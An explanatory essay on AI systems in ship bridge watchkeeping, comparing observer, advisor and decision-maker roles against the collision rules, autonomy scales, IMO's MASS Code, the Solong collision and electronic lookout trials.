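# AI on the ship's bridge as observer, advisor or decision-maker

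## The bridge watch and the three roles AI can take in it

Ships have carried automatic aids to navigation for decades. Autopilots hold a heading, radars track other traffic, and electronic charts warn of shallow water ahead. Newer systems use artificial intelligence to do more of an officer's work on the bridge, the compartment from which the crew navigate and steer. Some detect and identify other craft in camera images. Others work out how the ship could avoid a collision, and some can also carry out the manoeuvre. Shipowners, regulators and crews have to decide how much of this work to hand over. That is hard to decide for navigation as a whole, because keeping a watch consists of several tasks, and international law attaches duties to each of them.

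### Who keeps the watch

The master, or captain, bears overall responsibility for the ship but cannot be on the bridge day and night, so the deck officers take turns keeping watch. Under the *Standards regarding watchkeeping* of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, the officer in charge of the watch is the master's representative and has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the collision rules. This officer of the watch may not leave the bridge until another officer takes over. If the master comes to the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master has specifically taken over and both of them understand this.

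The officer must call the master at once in fog, when other ships' movements cause concern, when equipment breaks down, and whenever in doubt. The officer must still use the helm, engines and whistle without waiting for the master if the situation requires it. The master decides how many people the watch needs and is responsible for how the bridge team works, as the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025) sets out for British ships.

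Two other people may share the bridge. A lookout watches and listens, and must have no other duty that interferes with this. A helmsperson steers by hand when the autopilot is off. In the competence list in Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *STCW Table A-II/4*, for example, the lookout reports the approximate bearing of a light, sound signal or object, and the helmsperson follows helm orders in English and can switch between autopilot and hand steering. The bridge must never be empty, but in daylight the officer may be the only lookout if the officer has assessed the situation carefully, weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers allow it, and help can come to the bridge immediately.

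The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships* (1999) divides the bridge watch into five functions: navigation, manoeuvring, communication, steering and lookout. The master or the officer of the watch is responsible for the first three. Between looking out and manoeuvring, the officer has to assess the situation and decide what to do. Margareta Lützhöft and Thomas Porathe, in a chapter of Lützhöft and Earthy's *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, give the watch two purposes, avoiding collisions and monitoring the voyage. These can conflict, because a turn that clears another ship may lead into shallow water. The officer therefore keeps an up-to-date mental picture of traffic and surroundings, and has plans ready for an evasive manoeuvre or a breakdown.

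### The instruments, and the alarm that checks on the officer

Officers build that picture first by looking out of the windows. Radar adds the distance and direction of objects, including those hidden by darkness or fog, and its plotting function tracks them and calculates how close they will come. It can also show the effect of a trial manoeuvre before the officer orders it. It may miss small or weak echoes. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives the name, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast, so it shows only craft with a working transmitter. The electronic chart (ECDIS) displays the ship's position and planned route and warns when the water ahead is too shallow for the safety settings the officer has entered. Officers also talk to other ships by radio, normally in English.

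When no traffic calls for a change of course, the autopilot usually steers, holding a heading or following a route that a human has set. The officer must test manual steering at least once a watch. IMO warns in its standards that, with the autopilot on, it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation reach the point where an officer without assistance must break off the lookout to take emergency action. Lützhöft and Porathe describe a wider design philosophy in which automatic systems do the routine work dependably and people are the backup when those systems fail or meet a situation they cannot handle.

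An officer alone at night may also fall asleep or fall ill while the autopilot holds the heading, and the bridge navigational watch alarm is meant for this case. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), the alarm stays silent for 3 to 12 minutes, a period only the master can set. Then a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody presses a reset button, an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds a further alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is. Ninety seconds after that, it alerts other crew members. On larger ships this last delay may be up to three minutes, to give the master or back-up officer time to reach the bridge.

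The 2002 standards included an automatic mode, in which the alarm came on with the autopilot. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, told owners that IMO has since advised ships not to use this mode. The rest of the design has lasted, and IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft revision of the technical test standard, still incorporates the 2002 requirements.

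Pressing the watch alarm's button every few minutes shows that someone is awake, but not that they have seen the ship on the starboard bow. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MCA safety spotlight* (2025) linked poor lookout and poor watchkeeping to several recent collisions and groundings involving deaths and serious injuries. It also reminded crews that the watch alarm and the radar's proximity alarms support a lookout but do not replace one.

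### The collision rules

The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG) have been in force since July 1977, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1781 (M+F) Amendment 2 Navigation Safety* (2016). They cover every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can use. The US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains the full text. A few of the rules matter most for what software might do on a bridge.

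Rule 2 governs how all the other rules are applied. An owner, master or crew who follow the rules are still responsible if they neglect a precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen or by the special circumstances of the case. A crew must also take account of special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. An officer who follows the other rules to the letter can therefore be in the wrong.

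Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions, in order to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Whether a camera can count as part of that lookout is a separate legal question.

Under Rule 7, a ship must use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and if there is any doubt, the crew must treat the risk as real. The classic test is the compass bearing, the direction in which the other ship lies. If the bearing does not appreciably change as the other ship approaches, the two are on course to meet. But a risk can exist even when the bearing is changing, particularly at close range or near a very large ship or a tow. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

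Rule 8 governs the avoiding action. If the circumstances allow, a ship must act positively and in ample time, and any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily, by eye or on radar. The ship should avoid a succession of small changes. The ships must pass at a safe distance, a duty that does not carry the same condition about circumstances. The crew must keep checking until the other vessel is past and clear, and the ship must slow down or stop if necessary. The rule does not define "ample time" in minutes or "safe distance" in miles.

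How two ships meet determines which of them must give way. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one ahead. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). The third situation is a crossing, which Healy and Sweeney (1992) called the most inherently dangerous of the three in *The Starboard Hand Rule Under the 1972 Collision Regulations*. They attributed substantially more clear-weather collisions to crossings than to either of the others.

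When two ships are crossing, Rule 15 requires the ship that has the other on her starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires this "give-way" ship to take early and substantial action, as far as possible, to keep well clear.

The other ship is the "stand-on" ship, and under Rule 17 her duties change as the distance shrinks. At first she must keep her course and speed so that the give-way ship can plan around her. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, she may manoeuvre, but in a crossing she should, if possible, avoid turning to port (left) for a ship on her port side. When the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on ship must act. The middle stage was partly new in the 1972 rules. The US Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the stand-on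 ship would be free to act somewhat earlier than before. The officer on the stand-on ship has to judge when each new stage begins, because no signal marks the change.

Rules 15 to 17 apply only when one ship is visible from the other. In fog, when the ships detect each other by radar alone, Rule 19 applies instead. Neither ship then has the right to stand on, and each must take avoiding action in ample time if a close encounter is developing.

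### A crossing in numbers

Two quantities describe an encounter of this kind. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance between two ships if neither manoeuvres, and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they take to reach it. Let r be the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. After a time t the distance between them is |r + vt|, which is smallest when

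TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

and the distance at that moment is

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|.

A negative TCPA means that the closest point is already past.

For example, two power-driven ships might meet in clear weather and open water. Own ship steers north at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The other ship is 6 nautical miles away to the north-east (bearing 045°) and steers west at 14 knots. With the east component first and the north component second, r is (4.24, 4.24) miles and v is (−14, −15) knots. Then r·v is about −123 and |v|² is 421, so TCPA is 0.292 hours, or 17.5 minutes. At that moment the other ship is 0.15 mile east and 0.14 mile south of own ship, so the CPA is about 0.2 mile, or under 400 metres, which is less than the length of the largest container ships.

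Own ship must give way because the other ship is on her starboard side. If she carries on, she will also cross ahead of the other ship, which she should avoid under Rule 15. The compass test also indicates a risk of collision, because after ten minutes the distance has fallen to 2.6 miles while the bearing has changed by less than three degrees.

The remedy is a turn to starboard, to pass behind the other ship. The turn must be large enough, because a turn of about 4° would cancel the small margin by which own ship was going to cross ahead and put the two on an exact collision course. A turn of 10° gives a CPA of only 0.35 mile, while a turn of 30°, to a heading of 030°, gives about 1.4 miles. The same 30° turn gives only 0.9 mile if the officer waits six minutes, and 0.3 mile after twelve. These figures treat the turn as instantaneous. A real ship takes time to respond to the helm and would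 pass somewhat closer. The figures also assume that the other ship holds its course and speed, as Rule 17 initially requires.

### Observer, advisor, decision-maker

An AI system can take three roles in this crossing. As an observer, it detects, tracks and warns, but proposes no manoeuvre. As an advisor, it proposes a manoeuvre, which is carried out only if a human orders it. As a decision-maker, it chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out unless a human stops it. Engineers and regulators also use numbered scales of autonomy with finer steps, but these three roles can be distinguished by whether the system selects a manoeuvre and whether a human must order it.

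| Role | Who chooses the manoeuvre? | What does the ship do if no human responds? |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The officer, who also has to devise it | Carries on |
| Advisor | The officer, with a proposal from the system | Carries on |
| Decision-maker | The system | Turns |

An AI observer warns the officer of a ship on the starboard bow with a CPA of 0.2 mile and a TCPA of 17.5 minutes. The officer still has to check the bearing, recognise a crossing in which own ship gives way, look for other traffic and shallow water to starboard, choose 030° and order the turn. A radar with a CPA alarm already does part of the observer's job.

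An AI advisor would add a proposal to the display, such as steering 030° to pass 1.4 miles clear. The officer can accept it, choose a larger turn or a reduction in speed instead, or reject it because the system has missed a fishing boat. The officer still decides, but starts from the system's proposal. IMO's watchkeeping standards already cover a similar human case, the pilot who comes aboard with local knowledge. The pilot's presence does not relieve the officer of any duty. An officer who doubts the pilot's intentions must ask and, if the doubt remains, call the master and take whatever action is necessary in the meantime.

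An AI decision-maker chooses 030° and turns the ship without waiting for approval. The officer may be watching and may have time to cancel the manoeuvre.

The same software could fill any of the three roles, depending on how the owner sets it up, and its role can differ from how it looks. If the screen shows a proposed turn and the ship makes it automatically after a sixty-second countdown, the system is a decision-maker, even though the display resembles advice. If the ship turns only after the officer presses "accept", the system is an advisor, even though the software then does all the steering. An ordinary autopilot is neither, because it moves the rudder only to hold a heading or follow a route that a person chose.

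The second question matters most when nobody answers. Suppose the watch alarm's silent period is set to its maximum of 12 minutes, and the officer resets the alarm when the other ship is 6 miles away, then falls asleep. The alarm reaches the master after twelve and a half minutes, when the ships are 1.7 miles apart with five minutes left. If the master takes three minutes to reach the bridge and then orders the 30° turn that would have been ample at the start, the turn will point the ship almost straight at the other. An observer or an advisor whose warnings sound only on the bridge makes no difference unless the noise wakes the officer. A decision-maker would have turned long before. But it would also have turned if it had mistaken a radar echo for a ship or failed to detect the fishing boat to starboard, and a sleeping officer would not have stopped it.

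## How scales of autonomy divide work between officer and machine

Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on scales that show how a task is divided between a person and a machine. Regulators and ship certifiers have since drawn up their own. The wording matters to shipowners because a ship with "autonomous" functions may come under a separate international code. It also matters to the officer of the watch, whose work can differ greatly between two ships with the same label.

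### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels in the form later researchers mostly use, and applies each to the crossing in which own ship should turn to 030°.

| Level | What the computer does | In the crossing | Role |
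|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | The officer works out the turn | Observer, or no AI at all |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The display marks every heading that would pass clear | Advisor |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The display shows 030°, 040° and a cut in speed | Advisor |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The display shows 030° | Advisor |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | The ship turns once the officer presses "accept" | Advisor |
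| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The ship turns after a countdown unless the officer cancels | Decision-maker |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The ship turns and a message appears | Decision-maker |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The ship turns and the officer has to look up why | Decision-maker |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | The ship turns, perhaps with no explanation | Decision-maker |
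| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The ship turns and the officer cannot stop her | None of the three |

The line between advisor and decision-maker runs between levels 5 and 6.

The scale sets no length for the veto period at level 6, so two ships at that level could give their officers quite different amounts of control. If the countdown starts when the ships are 6 miles apart and lasts sixty seconds, the turn to 030° clears the other ship by about 1.3 miles instead of 1.4. With a five-minute countdown, the distance falls to just under 1 mile. The longer period gives the officer a better chance of noticing the fishing boat to starboard, but it uses up sea room.

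The scale's ten levels are also of little use for comparing an AI observer with no AI at all. They grade help with deciding and acting, so an officer with only binoculars and an officer with an AI lookout both work at level 1.

### Four functions instead of one ladder

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different extent, so a system has a degree of automation for each one instead of a single number. The ten levels of automation mainly describe the third function.

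| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autopilot | No part | No part | No part | Holds the ordered heading |
| Radar with a CPA alarm | Finds echoes | Calculates CPA and TCPA | No part | No part |
| AI observer | Detects and identifies craft | Warns of a risk of collision | No part | No part |
| AI advisor | Detects and identifies craft | Assesses the encounter | Proposes 030° | Steers only on the officer's order |
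| AI decision-maker | Detects and identifies craft | Assesses the encounter | Chooses 030° | Turns the ship |

The profile shows combinations that a single level would hide. Suppose a system chooses and carries out turns but gets its information about other traffic only from AIS. It has a great deal of authority over the ship but detects traffic very poorly, because it misses any boat without a working AIS transmitter. An observer system with good cameras and radar would have far better information but no authority. The name of the role describes what a system may do, so a buyer still has to ask how much it can detect.

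Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to look first at how each level of automation would affect the people who work with the system, including their workload, situational awareness and skills, rather than automate as much as possible. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. By that standard, the right level of automation may be much higher for acquiring information than for deciding.

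### IMO's four degrees mix authority with location

IMO instead settled on four "degrees of autonomy" in 2018, when it began to check which of its treaties would hinder autonomous ships. It used them again in 2021 in MSC.1/Circ.1638, the circular that reported the results.

A ship at degree one has automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control its systems, and some operations may at times run unsupervised as long as seafarers are ready to take control. At degree two, people at another location control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, the ship is controlled remotely and has no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself.

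Degrees two and three describe where people are, degree four describes who decides, and degree one does some of both, so a single degree can cover very different divisions of authority. In the crossing, the officer on one degree-one ship might read the radar and choose 030° without any AI, while the officer on another might accept the software's proposal. On a third, the software might make the turn while the officer is busy at the chart table, since degree one allows some unsupervised operation. A higher degree doesn't always give software more authority, since a degree-three ship might have no AI in navigation if an operator ashore watches the camera images and orders every turn.

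| Who chooses the turn? | Officer on board | Operator ashore, seafarers on board | Operator ashore, no seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human, with or without warnings from an observer | One | Two | Three |
| A human, with a proposal from an advisor | One | Two | Three |
| A decision-maker | One or four | Two or four | Three or four |

If the degrees measured machine authority, the numbers would change from row to row. They change mostly from column to column.

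IMO had to consider where the people would be because it was looking for obstacles in its rules, many of which assume that a crew is aboard. It also described the degrees as non-hierarchical and recognised that a ship could operate at more than one of them on a single voyage. Problems arise when others read them as a ranking. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), for example, describes a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control, to ships that make decisions independently. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice-president of the classification society ABS, which inspects and certifies ships, calls autonomy a continuum that still relies on people, on board or ashore. He is right that people remain involved, but a continuum has only one dimension, and moving the officer ashore doesn't change who chooses the turn or what happens if nobody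 answers.

Another classification society, DNV, comes closer to the four-function approach in its AROS notations, its labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships. These treat navigation, engineering, operations and safety as separate groups of functions, so a shipowner can keep the officer in charge of collision avoidance while giving software more authority in the engine room. The modes are remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. In the crossing, decision support corresponds to the advisor, and supervised autonomy to a decision-maker with a person watching. Remote control differs from the other modes because it again describes where a person works.

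### The MASS Code's status, scope and timetable

IMO's newest instrument, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), does not sort ships into degrees of autonomy. The Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body responsible for ship safety, adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July on a voluntary basis. Its definition of a MASS still refers to a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", but IMO left the four degrees out of the definitions.

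The Code applies to cargo ships within chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and to any centre ashore from which people operate them. These ships are mostly larger ones on international voyages, although IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships in non-commercial service. It also applies only when the government whose flag the ship flies, called the "Administration", considers compliance with other instruments impracticable or insufficient.

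After the May session, IMO (2026) announced a plan for a binding code, with work on it due in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations called this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee's working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

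IMO wants an "experience-building phase" between the voluntary and the binding code, in which governments and industry report how the voluntary code works. The committee agreed in May to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for it. The committee also postponed some matters that directly affect the officer's work. For instance, it deferred discussion of Saudi Arabia's proposal that the Code should cover human-automation interaction to the experience-building phase.

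The committee will make its next decisions at its 112th session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter of invitation, gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026. The draft instructions for the working group include a framework for the experience-building phase, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository, and requests to other IMO bodies to review the Code. The committee is not due to adopt the binding version at this session.

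### Allocation by function and by phase of the voyage

In the MASS Code, IMO divides the work much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did. It defines a "control action" as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions", and an "agent" as the human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. "Autonomous" describes processes or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Because the term applies to processes and equipment, a ship can have one autonomous function and a crew who do everything else. IMO also states that the Code's provisions should apply to individual autonomous functions even where people on board handle others.

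Every ship under the Code needs a "concept of operations", a document that describes the ship's characteristics and how it will work. It should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which agents perform them, which agents supervise them, whether each agent is on board or ashore, and which other systems and personnel are involved. For the crossing, one such document might assign collision avoidance to software on the ship, supervised by the officer on the bridge. Another might assign the choice of manoeuvre to an operator ashore, with software that only warns. Both ships would have seafarers aboard, but the documents would show that the work is divided differently on each.

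Some of the old mixing of authority with location remains. IMO defines a "mode of operation" as the conditions under which the ship's functions run, "autonomous or remotely-operated, with or without persons on board". The concept of operations mostly corrects this, because a designer has to answer each question in a separate entry.

The mode may also change during the voyage. IMO treats a voyage phase as a part of the trip with a recognisable shift in surroundings, or as the period between the start and end of an operation. A shipowner could let software choose and carry out turns in the open ocean, but only let it propose them in coastal traffic. The concept of operations should include the procedure and criteria for switching modes. The division of work between officer and machine is also part of the ship's operational envelope, the stated conditions within which the ship may operate in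 a given mode.

For navigation, the Code has four sub-functions, and any or all of them may be autonomous or remotely operated:

- **Voyage planning** covers the route before and during the trip. The master must approve a plan, or a change to it, before the system may use it.
- **Situational awareness** covers the continuous collection and analysis of information and the prediction of what will happen next. In the crossing, this means finding the other ship and working out that the CPA is 0.2 mile.
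- **Collision and grounding avoidance** covers the choice of a timely action that follows COLREG. The action should not create another intolerable risk, so a turn to 030° is no good if it leads on to a shoal.
- **Route execution and monitoring** covers keeping the ship within predefined limits of deviation from the plan. The system should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan.

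A ship must meet the special requirements for a sub-function only if she will perform it autonomously or by remote operation. In the 2000 model's terms, situational awareness combines acquiring and analysing information, and collision avoidance consists mainly of deciding. An AI observer works on situational awareness, while an advisor or a decision-maker takes part in collision avoidance.

IMO expects the master to approve a changed voyage plan, but includes no such step for a turn to avoid a collision. That makes practical sense, since the turn may come too late if it needs approval first. However, software could then alter course by 30° for a ship on the starboard bow without the master's approval, yet would need it to move a waypoint (a planned turning point) by a few miles. The predefined limits of deviation therefore have to distinguish a temporary detour from a new plan.

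The designer cannot choose level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for any of these tasks, because IMO expects the people responsible for the ship to be able to supervise and override the system, and the ship must always have a human master.

### Is a machine lookout "autonomous"?

Under these definitions, control actions include acquiring information, and autonomous equipment determines control actions without human intervention. A camera system that scans the horizon and identifies ships by itself therefore seems to be autonomous, even though it cannot move the rudder.

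Much in the text supports this reading. It joins the four kinds of control action with "or", so one appears to be enough. IMO also lists situational awareness as a sub-function that may be autonomous by itself, which would make little sense if only equipment that chooses manoeuvres could qualify. A software lookout would also be an agent, because it performs a control action.

Paragraph 3 of the preamble limits this reading. Under it, "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS"; the ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions otherwise performed by the crew. Without this limit, almost every modern cargo ship would be a MASS, because ordinary radar plotting also follows echoes without human intervention and an AIS receiver continuously collects other ships' positions.

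The preamble settles less than it appears to. An AI lookout does augment a function that the crew otherwise perform, but the test relies on the word "autonomous", whose meaning is in doubt. The verb "determine" might make the test usable. Software that chooses where to point a camera and which shapes count as ships arguably determines something, whereas a receiver that only takes in signals does not. On that reading, the test would exclude AIS but probably not an AI observer.

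The condition in paragraph 2.1 is more helpful. Even if a ship has an autonomous function, the Code applies only when the flag government considers compliance with the existing instruments impracticable or insufficient. If the officer and a human lookout keep a full watch and the AI system gives them extra warnings, the ship can comply with the existing rules, so there is normally no reason to apply the Code. If the owner wants to replace the human lookout with cameras at night, the plan conflicts with the existing watchkeeping standards, and the government has a reason to apply the Code, including its requirements for situational awareness.

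The stronger reading is therefore that a machine lookout can be autonomous equipment without making the ship a MASS. Whether it does depends on whether the crew use it in addition to their own watch or in place of part of it, so the same camera and software could make one ship a MASS but not another. This reading gives effect to both the broad definition of a control action and the two passages that narrow the scope, while the alternatives have to ignore one or the other.

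Some doubt remains because "insufficient" is vague and each flag government interprets it for itself. Two governments could treat identical ships differently, at least until the experience-building phase produces a common practice. The summary that IMO published with the Code adds to the confusion by calling a *ship* autonomous if its technology can "control actions without human intervention". This applies the word to the ship instead of the equipment and omits the specified conditions. The Code's definition should prevail over the summary.

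### How the tasks depend on one another

Some researchers reject levels of autonomy altogether, as Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson did in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). When people and machines share a job, they depend on one another's work, and taking over one function changes the others. A scale that gives each function its own level can hide this, even if every level is correct.

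In the crossing example, suppose an owner assigns situational awareness to software and leaves collision avoidance to the officer. The officer formally keeps the decision, but may know much less when making it. An officer who has spent the last half hour looking out of the windows knows that the fishing boat to starboard keeps changing course, and may slow down instead of steering 030°, while one who has spent it on paperwork sees two symbols on a screen.

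Defenders of levels can reply that a scale may leave things out and still predict something useful. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation tended to improve routine performance but make people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was more likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The experiments largely used simulated tasks rather than watches at sea, so the size of the effect on a bridge is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the difference between an AI that observes and one that advises or decides can affect human performance.

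IMO's approach also deals with part of the objection. Under the MASS Code, a navigation system should coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands, and a risk assessment of one function should consider the consequences for others. These provisions are better suited to preventing conflicts between machines than to filling gaps in what an officer knows. A designer can more easily test whether the collision-avoidance software receives depth data from the chart than whether the officer is still aware of the surrounding traffic after the software has monitored it for two hours.

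Dividing work by function is still better than giving the whole ship a single number, but each entry also needs to note what the person must already know to do the remaining work and how long it takes to find out. IMO accepts the principle that crew members should receive enough information and "ample time" to understand the situation before they assume control. Like Rule 8 of the collision regulations, it does not specify how many minutes count as "ample".

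## The case for AI as an observer

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. The officer's attention drifts during hours without traffic, and the one ship that matters may appear at the end of the watch. Supporters of AI observers argue that a camera and a computer do not tire and can cover their whole field of view at once. Because the system only warns, judgement stays with the officer. In The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (2026), Yarden Gross, chief executive of the system maker Orca AI, describes software that takes over tedious, repeatable tasks while a human stays in the loop.

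Accident investigators also see a problem with human watchkeeping. In the annual report of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, published in July 2025 (MAIB, 2025), chief inspector Andrew Moll called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role. He wrote that humans "do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they are under-stimulated. He endorsed no product, and his remarks on merchant ships do not mention AI, though a poster in the gCaptain forum thread *MAIB Annual Report* wondered whether he was hinting that AI could do better.

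Moll also said that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a problem, according to the full statement reprinted by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS in *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*. This is awkward for supporters of AI observers, because an AI observer is such a function. Over the past decade, MAIB's investigators have often found bridge watch alarms switched off or silenced, according to Riviera (2025). An observer therefore helps only if it detects dangers that the officer would miss and the officer leaves it on and responds to it. There is much more evidence about detection than about response.

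### The tanker ahead of the Solong

One of Moll's examples was the container ship *Solong*, which ran at about 16 knots into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber carrying 220,000 barrels of jet fuel, on 10 March 2025. The collision killed Mark Pernia, a seaman working at the *Solong*'s bow. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision between the container ship* (2025) put visibility at between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. The *Solong*'s master, Vladimir Motin, had been alone on watch for nearly three hours, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout. The Independent's *Ship captain jailed over fatal crash off Yorkshire coast* reported that the tanker had been visible on the *Solong*'s radar for 36 minutes.

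Motin told the court that he had seen the tanker, waited until it was a mile away, and then pressed the wrong button when he tried to disengage the autopilot. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Mr Justice Baker (2026) found it more likely that he had kept no proper lookout and did not notice the tanker until impact or just before it. The lapse had probably begun about ten minutes before the tanker first appeared on radar, and it continued during and after a visit of 20 to 30 minutes by the chief engineer and the cook. Motin received six years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter.

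An AI observer could have been sounding a warning for half an hour, but its cameras would have contributed little. At 16 knots a ship covers 2 miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in less than one, so an ordinary camera would have found the tanker long after the radar did. A thermal camera might have done better. One on another anchored ship filmed the collision from about 1.8 miles away, according to Baker's sentencing remarks in *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026), although an exploding tanker is easy for a thermal camera to detect. The *Solong* needed an alert that reached somebody, and an ordinary radar with a CPA alarm can give one from the same echo an AI would use.

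Such an alert works only if it is switched on. Motin routinely sailed without the watch alarm, which Baker called a knowing breach of SOLAS, but the judge did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. A master who leaves the watch alarm off might also mute an AI observer. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) reports a proposal by the safety consultant David McFarlane for watch alarms that start automatically when a ship leaves port. McFarlane expected agreement through IMO to take four to ten years. AI observers would need similar protection against being muted, and perhaps a way to alert a second person.

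### From picture to warning

A machine lookout has to turn pictures into a short list of dangers, and it needs both colour and thermal cameras to do this. If a small fishing boat without AIS lies ahead at dusk, colour cameras record its shape and lights. Thermal cameras record differences in temperature, so they work equally well by day and night, and sunlight on the water does not dazzle them. But they cannot show the colours of navigation lights, and officers use the red and green sidelights to work out which way another vessel is heading.

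Software then has to pick the boat out of the picture. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (Prasad, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that finds the horizon, models the sea as background and subtracts it. Whatever remains may be an object. This is difficult because the camera moves with the ship, the waves move too, and a distant boat may barely differ in brightness from the water. Newer systems mostly use neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures to mark a patch of the image as "ship" or "buoy".

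Tracking software links the detections in successive frames to help distinguish a real boat, which should persist, from a wave crest that may resemble one for a moment. The system then tries to match each tracked object with a radar echo or an AIS report in the same direction. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so radar supplies the distance, and AIS can supply a name. Matching errors can be serious. If a fishing boat is in front of a container ship, the software may give the boat the ship's identity and distance, and remove the nearer danger from its list.

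The last step, a risk filter, calculates CPA and TCPA for each object and alerts the officer when both fall below set limits. If the boat gives no radar echo, the software can still judge the risk from the boat's compass bearing, as in Rule 7, and from how fast its image grows. An object approaching at constant speed doubles in apparent size when its distance halves. If the boat's image takes three minutes to double while its bearing stays the same, about three minutes remain before collision, whatever the distance.

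The best reason to add cameras is to detect small craft without AIS, which radar can also miss, but these craft also occupy the fewest pixels in the image. ABB, which develops such systems, acknowledges in *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* that humidity, poor light, low contrast, bad focus and vibration all affect cameras. Fog is particularly troublesome because neither an ordinary camera nor the officer can see through it.

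When an AI observer reports nothing, the sea may be empty, or the sun may have saturated the camera image. Jokela and Kauvo (2023), in *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements*, therefore want the system to check its own performance and alert the officer when it is working badly.

### What the trials measured

The Danish Maritime Authority wanted to know whether technology could keep a lookout while a bridge was temporarily unattended. To investigate, researchers from the Technical University of Denmark and the consultancy FORCE Technology compared software with navigators on Danish ferries (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019, *Electronic Outlook*). The navigators wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers noted when a navigator's gaze first settled on an object for at least a tenth of a second, and when the software first detected and classified the same object in recorded colour images.

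On average, the software detected objects 24 seconds earlier than the navigator, with a lead of 30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys. The standard deviation was 41 seconds, so the normal curve the researchers fitted implies that the navigator detected more than a quarter of the objects first. At 16 knots a ship covers about 200 metres in 24 seconds, which matters little in an encounter that takes 17 minutes to develop. Blanke and colleagues concluded that both the navigator and the software left adequate time for decisions.

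The average also takes no account of objects the software missed, because a time difference exists only for objects that both the navigator and the software found. In a check on 111 labelled images, the software found every nearby ship and buoy but only about two-thirds of the distant ships and one-third of the distant buoys. It also reported 34 ships and 6 buoys that did not exist, mostly by mistaking clouds or distant land for ships. The network was trained on only about 400 labelled images, and current products may well do better, but their makers would need a comparable trial to show it.

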